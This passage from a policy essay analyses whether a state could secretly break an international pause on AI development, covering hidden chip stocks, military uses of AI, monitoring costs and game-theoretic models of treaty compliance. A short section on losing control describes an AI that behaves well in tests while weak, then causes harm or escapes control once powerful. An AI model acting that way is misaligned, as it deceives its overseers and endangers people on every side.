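Ageing chips would make the slow programme even slower. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would have 48 percent left after seven years. By the square-root rule, its pace would fall to 69 percent of the original, so its researchers or its AI would have to become 45 percent more productive to restore that pace.

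Money is a smaller problem for a state than for a company. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a blog post about AI companies, estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. A company would have to raise that from investors without showing them its best product. The US or Chinese government could easily spread $50 billion over five years of its defence budget, though foreign analysts might notice an unexplained $10 billion a year.

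The lack of customers could also slow a secret project because developers may need to see how people use a model in order to improve it. But a restraint agreement would normally let a state keep serving customers with its declared models, so the state could collect usage data openly and pass it to the hidden site.

Secrecy also limits the number of staff, at least at first. The blog post suggests that a small team of scientists could eventually direct thousands of AI workers, whose managers could monitor everything they wrote and erase their memories. Such workers would be unlikely to defect. Monitoring human researchers would therefore stop being useful at about the time the programme was moving fastest.

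Readers of the post raised doubts about the idea as a whole. One expected AI to improve steadily and thought any sudden jumps would come from the largest developers. That would make a decisive lead less likely for a programme with few chips. The author also considered a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely, but plausible enough to worry about.

### From capability to power

If the programme succeeds, the violator will have very capable software. To dominate a rival that still has an army, it must use that software to affect the world outside the data centre. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, mentions drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyber weapons and inventions that nobody has yet imagined. These differ in what the violator would need besides the software. The times in the table are rough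 judgements.

| Use of the AI | What else the violator needs | Time | What the rival might see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data centres, power or military networks | Access to those networks | Days to months | Little |
| Better military plans | Commanders who trust them | Weeks to months | Little |
| Drone swarms or new missiles | Prototypes, tests and factories | Years | Tests and factories |
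| Finding submarines | New sensors, spread across the oceans | Years | Some of the ships and equipment |
| Much faster economic growth | Chips, robots and power stations | Years | Almost everything |

Cyberattacks are the fastest way to make a secret lead decisive, and they might do so without conquest. If the violator could keep its rival's data centres disabled, the rival could not restart its own programme, and a lead of a few months might grow to years. But engineers can repair machines and disconnect them from outside networks, so the violator would have to keep attacking. The first large attack would probably reveal the violation while the rival could still retaliate with missiles and aircraft.

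The slower routes would reveal much of the secret. A superhuman AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but someone would still have to obtain the materials, build the machines that make the drones, and test the results. AI could shorten this work, and robots might eventually do most of it. But a country that rapidly built robot factories would be easy to spot from space.

Economic power would come slowly for the same reason. According to the same commentary, once AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run. A secret programme has little compute by definition, so it could run far less AI than other countries, even if its AI were better than theirs.

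Armed forces also take time to adopt new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said in an interview for OpenAI that the military effect of AI depends mainly on whether the armed forces can assimilate it (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026, *AI and International Security*). Secrecy would slow adoption further, because officers cannot train with a system their government is hiding from them.

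Pruet and colleagues also estimated that the United States had more than five million graphics chips for AI, enough to generate several times as much text in a day as humanity has ever published in books. Output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power. They suggested that either the AI was not good enough or nobody had learned how to use it. Better AI may well solve the first problem, but a hidden programme would have few people and organisations to learn how to use it.

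### Could nuclear retaliation survive?

A violator that wanted to impose its will on a nuclear power would have to disable nearly all of that power's nuclear weapons. Suppose the cheated state could launch 500 warheads and the violator had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, five would survive. Even at 99.9 percent, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one survived. These figures assume that each warhead is stopped or survives independently of the others, but a flaw in the command system might let the violator stop them all at once. The violator would have to be extremely confident that such an attack would work, and it could hardly rehearse the attack on the real system without risking discovery.

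Submarines are the hardest of these weapons to find. Pruet and colleagues consider a hypothetical world in which AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030, producing a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades, and such progress could make them detectable before the last one entered service. But the example concerns scientific knowledge, and a government would still have to build the sensors and place them across large parts of the ocean. In the meantime, its rival could add decoys or other weapons, if it understood the danger.

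Experts disagree about how much AI would change nuclear deterrence. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AI that matches people across most tasks would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within more people's reach. If states could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, a violator's lead could be enormous without being decisive in Bostrom's sense.

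### The comparison with the first atomic bomb

Before the United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, its scientists had estimated the explosive power, and after the test its commanders knew roughly what one bomb would do to a city. A state that secretly builds better AI has no comparable estimate. It might know that its system outperforms every other on programming or science tests, but not whether this would let it win a war. An article in War on the Rocks therefore calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Experience with inspections can help to design an AI agreement, but it does not show how much a lead in AI is worth.

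Even the atomic bomb, whose effect was known, did not clearly give the United States a decisive advantage. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the weapon. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941–1942, and that losing a few cities might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. A third pointed out that a government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of world dominance and destruction.

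A temporary monopoly gives a state a reason to act before the monopoly ends. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had nuclear weapons. The American government did not. The post adds that superintelligence might give a government a less monstrous option, such as changing a rival's regime without bloodshed. That could make restraint less likely, because a leader who would never destroy a city might still be willing to do this.

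Neither state can be sure whether the violator's lead is decisive, whereas states could predict what a bomb would do to a city. This uncertainty gives the violator a reason to avoid open conflict, but it gives the cheated state a reason to respond early and perhaps too violently.

### The premise in dispute

There is a coherent case that a secret lead could become decisive. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AI that can do any remote job to speed up AI research and lead to vastly superhuman AI in about a year, which would then speed up every other field of science and technology. On this view, a secret programme could achieve more than people could with the same chips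 and factories, because a system much cleverer than any human scientist would find better algorithms, cheaper weapons and weaknesses in a rival's defences that no human planner has thought of. Its lead could therefore become decisive before anyone saw a factory.

Those who doubt that a secret lead could become decisive can still accept that AI will become superhuman. They argue that research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and armies need equipment. A hidden programme is short of all three, and it will remain slow unless it acquires more, which makes it easier to find. Its rival also has a large economy, a nuclear arsenal and far more chips, which it can use to catch up once it finds the programme.

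The two sides disagree about whether intelligence can substitute for physical resources. If it can, a small hidden stock of chips might be enough both to accelerate AI research and to overpower a rival. Otherwise, the programme is likely to stall first in its research, for lack of chips, and then in using its results, for lack of other physical resources. Anyone who thinks that clever software can make up for missing hardware will therefore tend to be pessimistic about both the feedback loop and the step from capability to power, even though these look like separate questions.

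The limited evidence favours the doubters where the hidden stock of chips is small. AI progress so far has needed rapidly growing amounts of compute, and Aschenbrenner's own forecast is that electricity will constrain new data centres more than money will, which suggests that such a project would be hard to hide. But this evidence comes from a time when people did nearly all the research, so it is a weaker guide to what superhuman researchers could do. A decisive lead also becomes a serious possibility if the violator has hidden a large share of a great power's chips, or if the parties paused when AI was already close to automating research.

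### Losses short of decisive

A secret lead could hurt the other state long before it became decisive. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to affect the balance between states through faster science, better planning and a clearer understanding of what rivals are doing. They argue that general technologies and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, for example, was a device for merchant ships that let European navies reach countries they could not threaten before.

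Better intelligence is the advantage a violator could most easily use without giving itself away. AI could search intercepted messages, find flaws in foreign software and predict a rival's decisions. Pruet and colleagues report that AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts. A violator could also use AI to find out what the inspectors suspect. If that cut the monthly chance of discovery from 5 to 2.5 percent, the programme would stay hidden for 40 months on average instead of 20, and the secret gain would double even if the programme advanced no faster.

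Better military planning is nearly as easy to hide. A general staff could use the system to compare thousands of plans for a blockade or to look for gaps in a rival's air defences, and tell its officers that ordinary analysts had done the work. The advantage might be modest, but the cheating state would use it in a crisis, when the other state did not know about it.

The cheating state would have to delay most economic gains, because selling a service better than any permitted AI would expose it. It could still use the hidden system to trade in financial markets, design chips or develop drugs, and credit the results to people. Once the cheating was discovered, it could sell the system openly and win customers while its rival was still restarting AI development. The cheated state might recover the technical lead in a few months but take much longer to win back those customers.

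A lead is useful in negotiation only if the other side believes in it, so the violator would have to reveal the programme, or at least hint at it. The violator could then offer to return to the agreement on better terms, such as a higher limit on its own chips. The cheated state might accept rather than race from behind. The violator would lose its reputation for honesty but gain a permanent advantage, without either side having come close to a decisive lead.

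### If the violator loses control

Developers could also lose control of the AI they secretly build. Shulman and Armstrong warn that a system might behave well in tests while it is weak but cause great harm once it is powerful, because more resources and better protection against attack help with almost any goal. A violator would keep most of the benefits of success, but such a failure would harm everyone, including the cheated state, which would have had no part in the decision to build the system.

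This loss does not depend on the size of the lead. A secret programme could cause a catastrophe without overtaking anyone if it reached a dangerous level of capability, which could be just above the level at which the parties paused. An uncontrolled system would not need a decisive advantage either, since it could do immense damage even if it were eventually destroyed. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of reaching a dangerous level and then a 30 percent chance of escaping control. Its rival faces a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, whether the rival was ahead or behind.

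Some of the measures that keep a programme hidden would make an accident more likely. The programme would have no outside auditors, few colleagues to raise objections and no public reports of smaller failures that others could learn from. If it used AI workers to reduce the risk of leaks, it would also have fewer people watching the AI. The scarcity of chips is a partial safeguard, because it slows the programme and gives staff more time to notice problems.

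The cheated state's response could add to the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, which *AI arms race* summarises, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. The risk of disaster can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Surprisingly, it also rises when the teams know more, for example about how far the others have got.

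A violator that thinks it is alone has less reason to hurry, apart from the fear of discovery. Once the cheated state finds the secret programme and restarts its own, two hostile teams are competing, and the cheated state knows it is behind. Restarting protects it against falling further behind, but not against a disaster in the violator's laboratory. To prevent such a disaster, it would have to get the secret programme shut down or made safer, perhaps by sharing its own safety research with the violator.

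## When the risk of being cheated rules an agreement out

A government that thinks its rival might cheat may still gain by signing, if it would catch most violations early and lose little from the rest. It may also do better to refuse, even with an honest rival, if the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. Gan quantifies this choice in a game where two countries, a leader and a follower, decide at each review date whether to continue a pause in AI development.

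### Where the payoffs come from

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control over its rival is worth another 4. The two would share control equally in an open race or under a kept agreement. A catastrophe would wipe out all of this value, and its probability rises with the number of countries advancing. Each payoff is

chance of survival × (1 + 4 × share of control) − cost

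| Outcome for one country | Chance of survival | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 90% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 80% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 60% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The rival cheats and it does not respond | 80% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A state that is cheated ends up only 0.4 worse off than it would in a race. By waiting, it gives up a share of control worth 1.2, but it saves 0.6 in development costs and gains 0.2 from the lower risk of catastrophe.

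### How much monitoring deters a cheat

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses it. If the follower refuses, the result is an open race. If it accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, monitors have the same chance of detecting this each month. If they detect it in time, the other country restarts, and both get a payoff of 1.0, the same as in an open race.

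A country that complies gets 2.5, before the cost of monitoring. If it cheats and nobody stops it, it gains another 0.7, and if its rival catches it in time, it loses 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time, p, satisfies

p × 1.5 = (1 − p) × 0.7

which gives p = 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 percent. With a constant rate of findings, m, and a response window of w months, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32 percent when m × w equals ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Hence:

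least monitoring that deters = 0.383 ÷ response window

On the first day of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader. Gan assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so the response window is also 12 months, and deterring the follower from cheating requires a detection rate of 0.032 a month. At that rate, a secret programme would stay hidden for 31 months on average, much longer than the follower needs. But the one-in-three chance of discovery within the first 12 months is enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

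Deterring a rival from cheating takes a much lower chance of timely detection than reliably stopping it would. A rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so the leader is relying on its rival to value the outcomes roughly as Gan does. If the rival valued an unanswered breach at 4.0 instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, deterring it would take a 50 percent chance of timely detection.

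### How much monitoring the parties would pay for

A kept agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Lower catastrophe risk accounts for 0.9 of this and lower development costs for 0.6. Neither country would spend more than the whole 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the price at 27 for each expected finding a month, so

most monitoring they will pay for = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month

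An agreement is possible only if the most monitoring that would be worth accepting is at least as much as deterrence requires. These two limits are equal when the response window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With any less time to respond, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a breach would outweigh the agreement's value.

The window shrinks during the pause because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing.

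| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of a kept agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would do better to race. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but each country would have to give up 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5.

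The same budget limits how much protection a country can buy. If both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, they would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time. A government that would sign only if it could stop nine out of ten attempts would need more than three times the monitoring that either country would pay for.

Passing both tests doesn't guarantee an agreement. If each country expects the other to cheat, each prefers to advance, so a race remains possible at every level of monitoring.

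### How far a government has to trust its rival

Neither limit depends on the victim's payoff of 0.6. If Gan replaced it with −10, which would mean ruin, the agreement would still last until month 18.9, because a country in his game knows its rival's payoffs and a rival that monitoring deters never cheats. A real government would worry that it had misjudged its rival, so the size of the loss would matter a great deal.

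Suppose the government thinks there is some chance that its rival will cheat in spite of the monitoring. Signing is better than racing if that chance is below

(K − R) ÷ (K − V)

where K is the value of a kept agreement, R the value of a race and V the average value of being cheated, with the cost of monitoring taken off K and V. At the start of Gan's pause, K is 1.64 and R is 1.0. A cheated country finds out in time in 32 percent of cases and gets 1.0. Otherwise it gets 0.6. The average is 0.73, and after paying 0.86 for monitoring it is left with −0.13. The highest tolerable chance of cheating is therefore

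(1.64 − 1.0) ÷ (1.64 + 0.13) = 36 percent

This falls to 17 percent by month 12 and to about 2 percent by month 18. A government that was fairly confident in its rival at the start might reasonably leave the agreement later, even if its opinion of the rival had not changed.

In this example, the cost of monitoring does more to rule out the agreement than the harm from being cheated. If the same monitoring were free, the government could sign even if its rival had an 85 percent chance of cheating, because an unanswered breach leaves it only a little worse off than a race. But if an unanswered breach would leave it at −10, it should refuse if the chance of cheating is above 7 percent, even at the start of the pause. Governments that disagree about whether a secret lead could become decisive will therefore disagree about how much trust an agreement requires.

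### What moves the date

Month 18.9 depends on many assumptions. The table shows how the last date changes when Gan alters one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
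| A full-speed race takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would win 60% | 2.9 |
| The rivals are equal, and a lead of 12 months is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | Never |

Even if the leader expects to do well in a race, the follower may be the one that breaks the agreement. In Gan's model, the states share control in the same proportions whether they keep the agreement or race. If the follower's share is smaller, it gains less by complying and is more tempted to cheat, so it needs more monitoring but is willing to pay for less.

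The last row is the most discouraging for an agreement between close rivals. Halving the cost of monitoring would make such an agreement possible, because the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months the follower would need to overtake.

A large advantage in compute can make up for a short lead. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, an agreement can start under Gan's formula only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead of a rival with equal compute, 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter as much, or 2.3 months ahead of one with a sixteenth. The United States leads China by about six and a half months and has roughly 16 times as much compute, so on these assumptions the two countries could start a pause now and keep it going until about month 16. The pause would have to end sooner if China learned from the United States, and the result depends on payoffs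 that nobody has measured.

### How much weight the model can bear

These results come from one preprint. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he presents the dates as consequences of his inputs, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more reliable than the dates. If chips accumulate while the permitted level of AI stays fixed, cheating gets faster and deterring it takes more monitoring.

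The price of monitoring does not include the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that a rival could learn too much from inspections. If that danger added 20 to Gan's price of 27, the agreement would fail on the first day.

Gan also treats being overtaken as losing, although the overtaken leader in his simulation still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, a follower's breach in his example would not be decisive, and the month 18.9 limit would not apply. In his game, a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because its holder could use it for sabotage or coercion before the other side recovered.

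Whether the agreement can hold also depends on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. In the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but the AI Futures Project scenario on which Gan bases the rest of his model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a cheated leader would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement therefore holds only from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement ends almost at once.

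Any agreement that relies on restarting as the punishment has a serious problem. The more people fear a race, the more they want an agreement and the less believable it is that they would race to enforce it. A narrower response, such as disabling the secret data centre, might avoid the problem, but the countries Gan describes can only restart or wait.

The game covers one review date at a time and assumes that every finding is true. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since each country would have more future cooperation to lose, while false alarms would make it harder. Gan acknowledges both effects but does not estimate which is larger.

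### Why domestic oversight comes first

In *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon of the American research institute RAND model the earlier step of making inspection possible. They describe a two-stage game between rivals approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the first stage, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI companies, beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second, the states choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

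Sytsma and Moon conclude that a state cannot prove its compliance if it doesn't know what its own companies are doing. A government with no register of chips and no right to audit data centres may honestly promise to stop and still have no evidence to show an inspector. Mutual restraint can then fail even when both governments want it. Each may also hesitate to build the necessary oversight because it doubts that the other will, leaving nobody able to check either country's industry.

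In Gan's model, by contrast, the parties can buy any amount of monitoring at a fixed price as soon as they agree. The RAND model suggests that this price depends on choices the governments made years earlier. Registers, licences and audits are therefore more urgent than Gan's dates imply, because a government that starts building them only after signing may use up much of the period in which the agreement could hold.

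In both models, the more reluctant party sets the limit. According to RAND, whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that finds transparency more burdensome, so it may make sense for the other to offer technical help or a shared monitoring system. In Gan's example, monitoring costs one country 54 per unit and the other 27, and the first would refuse to sign. If they split the total evenly and each paid 40.5, the critical window would be 10.3 months, and the agreement could start and last for nearly six months.

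In both models, the agreement becomes harder to sustain as time passes, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, the reason is chips. In Sytsma and Moon's, it is that less time remains to punish a cheater. Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain of 6 and that a state has a 50 percent chance of being caught soon afterwards, which would cost it 0.5 a month until AGI arrives. If AGI is 36 months away, the expected punishment is 9, and the state complies. If AGI is six months away, the expected punishment is 1.5, and the state cheats. These numbers are invented, but they show how inspections could detect cheating as well as before and yet no longer deter it. Believing that AGI is near would have the same effect, even if the belief were wrong.

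RAND therefore recommends arrangements that tie what a state receives after AGI to how it behaved before, and advises governments to create them while ordinary punishment still works. A state that cheated might, for instance, forfeit its share of a common fund or its access to foreign chip factories. Such a penalty could deter a state that expected to gain a modest lead by cheating, but would do little to deter one that expected to become strong enough to take what it wanted.

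### How much fear of catastrophe helps

A state that would suffer from an accident with its own AI has some reason not to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Sytsma and Moon find that this risk deters some violations but not those aimed purely at reaching AGI first, which can be deterred only if they can be detected.

Gan's payoffs give a rough estimate of the effect's size. His cheater faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 10 percent if the agreement is kept. Without that extra risk, the payoff from cheating would be 3.7, and deterring it would take about 50 percent more monitoring. If the cheater put the risk of catastrophe from its secret programme at 34 percent, cheating would be worth no more than complying, and deterring it would take no monitoring.

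Above that level of fear, the two countries no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer to pause as long as the other did, and would advance only if it expected the other to advance. Inspections would then serve more to reassure each side than to frighten it. Some supporters of an international halt think governments would see the situation this way if they understood the danger of superintelligence.

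But shared fear may not remove the temptation to cheat altogether. Governments that thought AI very dangerous would set a low limit, and either could then gain some advantage by slightly exceeding it, with little extra danger. Fear could replace inspection only if governments also feared that small step, and not just superintelligence. States do sometimes keep promises when breaking them would serve their narrow interests, but it would be risky to sign on that basis alone.

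### A cheat who only wants to slow the other side

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China might sign an agreement just to slow the United States. China might then cheat as well, but that would put the slowdown at risk, since the United States could restart if it found out.

Suppose an American pause is worth an extra 0.5 to China in Gan's game. Successful cheating still brings China 0.7 more than compliance, but getting caught now leaves it 2.0 worse off instead of 1.5. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating therefore falls from 32 to 26 percent.

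A small secret programme would be even easier to deter. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance of success, would do no harm if it failed unnoticed, and would bring back the race if discovered. China would then expect to gain 0.07 from cheating and to lose 1.5 times the chance of discovery, so a 5 percent chance of discovery would be enough to make the expected loss larger than the expected gain. This calculation fails if the United States is so reluctant to end the agreement that it overlooks small violations.

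China's gain from slowing America is a stronger argument against signing an agreement than against trusting China to comply with one. If the United States loses the same 0.5 from the pause that China gains, a kept agreement is worth 2.0 to it, only 1.0 more than a race. The United States is also more tempted to cheat, and at the start of the pause the monitoring needed to deter it would impose a loss of about 1.8, so no agreement is possible. With the other inputs unchanged, a US loss of about 0.25 from the pause would be enough to rule out an agreement.

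Whether the United States would lose that much depends partly on how much China relies on American AI progress. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. This would limit what a secret programme could achieve during a pause, and the American lead would not simply disappear. The argument is less reassuring if the pause requires American companies to publish their research, as Plan A does, because China could then keep learning from them.

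The same reader later suggested that Plan A amounts to the United States giving up part of its lead so that the world gains several years of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). On this view, Washington should expect China to cheat in small ways and eventually leave, but should sign anyway. That could be sensible for a country with a comfortable lead and a great fear of racing, but it would be a poor choice for one that could not safely fall behind even briefly.

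### Stopping further from the danger

A proposal from September 2026 would cap AI at a level chosen so that a well-equipped team would need two to three years to get from there to dangerous AI. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed for a breakout time of one year. Under the proposal, AI counts as dangerous if it can develop its own successors without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

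The longer target allows for error. An estimate of three years might turn out to be one, which would still leave governments some time to act, whereas an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. Under Gan's formula, 0.016 findings a month would deter cheating if the response window were 24 months, half the rate needed for a 12-month window. But if the parties set up that much monitoring and the true window was 12 months, they would have a 17 percent chance of catching a cheat in time instead of the 32 percent they needed.

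The author thinks that AI may be only one or two years from developing its own successors, so a breakout time of two to three years would require rolling back existing AI capabilities. The proposal suggests deleting at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Companies would lose products that cost them billions, and users would lose the benefits of those products. A violator could still start from the best models whose weights are already public. A government would also have trouble proving that it had kept no copy, and a single hidden copy would cancel much of the effect.

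The permitted level would fall further if better methods leaked. For example, if somebody published a way to get 20 percent more from the same chips, the authority in charge of the pause might order the newest permitted model deleted. That would protect the breakout time, but no company could rely on keeping a model, and the two governments would have to keep agreeing on an estimate they have strong reasons to dispute. Without an agreed way to settle such disputes, an adjustable limit would probably fail the first time it was adjusted.

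### Limiting chips

Chip limits can lengthen breakout time too, so the parties could tighten one restriction and loosen the other. In the September proposal's rough illustration, a stronger permitted model with N chips might leave the same breakout time as a weaker one with 2N.

If both sides in Gan's model froze their stocks, the monitoring that deterred cheating on the first day would keep deterring it throughout the pause. Freezing stocks is probably the most direct way to make a long pause last.

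A freeze would also be very expensive. The Plan A scenario has the economy growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and lets each country's compute keep growing under a system of tradable permits. A freeze would give up much of that growth. Hidden chips would also matter more, because they would remain a significant share of total compute instead of shrinking to a trivial share as the total grew. And a cheated country would not have built up a larger stock of its own to help it catch up. A freeze therefore suits an agreement whose parties are confident of finding most hidden chips but worry about what a rival could do with its declared data centres.

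### Letting a rival disable the new chips

Plan A aims to keep the economic growth while limiting the consequences if the agreement collapses. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if a deal failed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it had prevented, because the parties might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute. If compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in 20 months and a hundredfold in 40. Under the square-root rule, those increases would make research about three or ten times as fast for the same level of AI. Kokotajlo wants the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which would return both sides roughly to where they started.

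A state's promise to destroy its own data centres after a quarrel isn't very believable, so each party would probably have to build new ones that its rival could disable, for instance by putting them on neutral territory or accepting a shutdown device that the rival controls. A country that expelled the inspectors would then lose most of its chips just when it wanted to use them, which would make an open breakout much slower.

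The drawback is that each country gives its rival power over part of its economy. By the time the agreement failed, hospitals, banks and factories might depend on those data centres. A false alarm could shut the data centres down, and a hostile government could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. In a crisis, each side might also hurry to disable the other's chips before losing its own. The honest party would lose its new chips too, so it would recover more slowly than the leader in Gan's simulation, which came back from behind because of the chips it had added during the pause. A secret programme would lose nothing, because its chips are hidden elsewhere.

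### Matching safety research

An agreement can also reduce the temptation to cheat by making compliance more valuable. Gan considers requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In his scenario, this requirement lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

He cuts the 10 percent risk in his game by the same proportion, to 6.8 percent. A kept agreement is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating brings a smaller gain, and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window shrinks from 6.89 to 5.44 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Each further percentage point cut from the risk makes the agreement last about two months longer.

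Somebody has to check that the research is real, and if this adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring, the term no longer extends the agreement. Inspectors who are already in the data centres might do it for much less. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which is a harder problem. Better methods of testing and controlling a model can help a secret programme as well as a permitted one, and Gan assumes that safety research has no such effect. Even so, the countries seem to give up the least under this term, because both have their own reasons to want the results.

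Matching safety research does little for the victim of a breach. It makes cheating less attractive, but it doesn't lengthen the time a secret programme needs or make the programme easier to detect.

### Ending on a fixed date

A fixed end date limits how long a cheating state can advance while its rival pauses. In Gan's 36-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 cannot overtake the leader before the leader resumes work. The dangerous period runs from month 18.9, when the parties can no longer afford enough monitoring, to month 31.8.

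A shorter pause could remove that period. A follower that starts cheating at month 18.9 needs 6.89 months to overtake, so it would succeed just before month 26. If the pause ended by then, attempts that started after month 18.9 would be too late to overtake, and affordable monitoring would deter the earlier ones. The follower could still narrow the gap before the pause ended, a smaller gain that Gan's payoffs do not include.

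A shorter pause would be less safe. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for 36 months. The 7 percent figure assumes that the follower's programme stops being a danger once the leader reaches the final level of AI. If it remained a danger, the risk after a 24-month pause would be 79 percent, so the benefit of any pause depends heavily on what happens when it ends.

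With a known end date, both sides also know when to be ready. They would probably assemble staff and prepare data in the last months, when an early start would be hard to distinguish from permitted preparation and, as in Sytsma and Moon's model, there would be little time left to punish it. Under Plan A, the pause can instead continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. This is safer if both sides comply, but if one cheats, there is no date by which the victim's exposure must end. The parties could combine the two approaches by agreeing to short terms that lapse unless both renew them. Each government could then reconsider its trust in the other at every renewal, although a country that had become faster at cheating could also demand a better deal each time.
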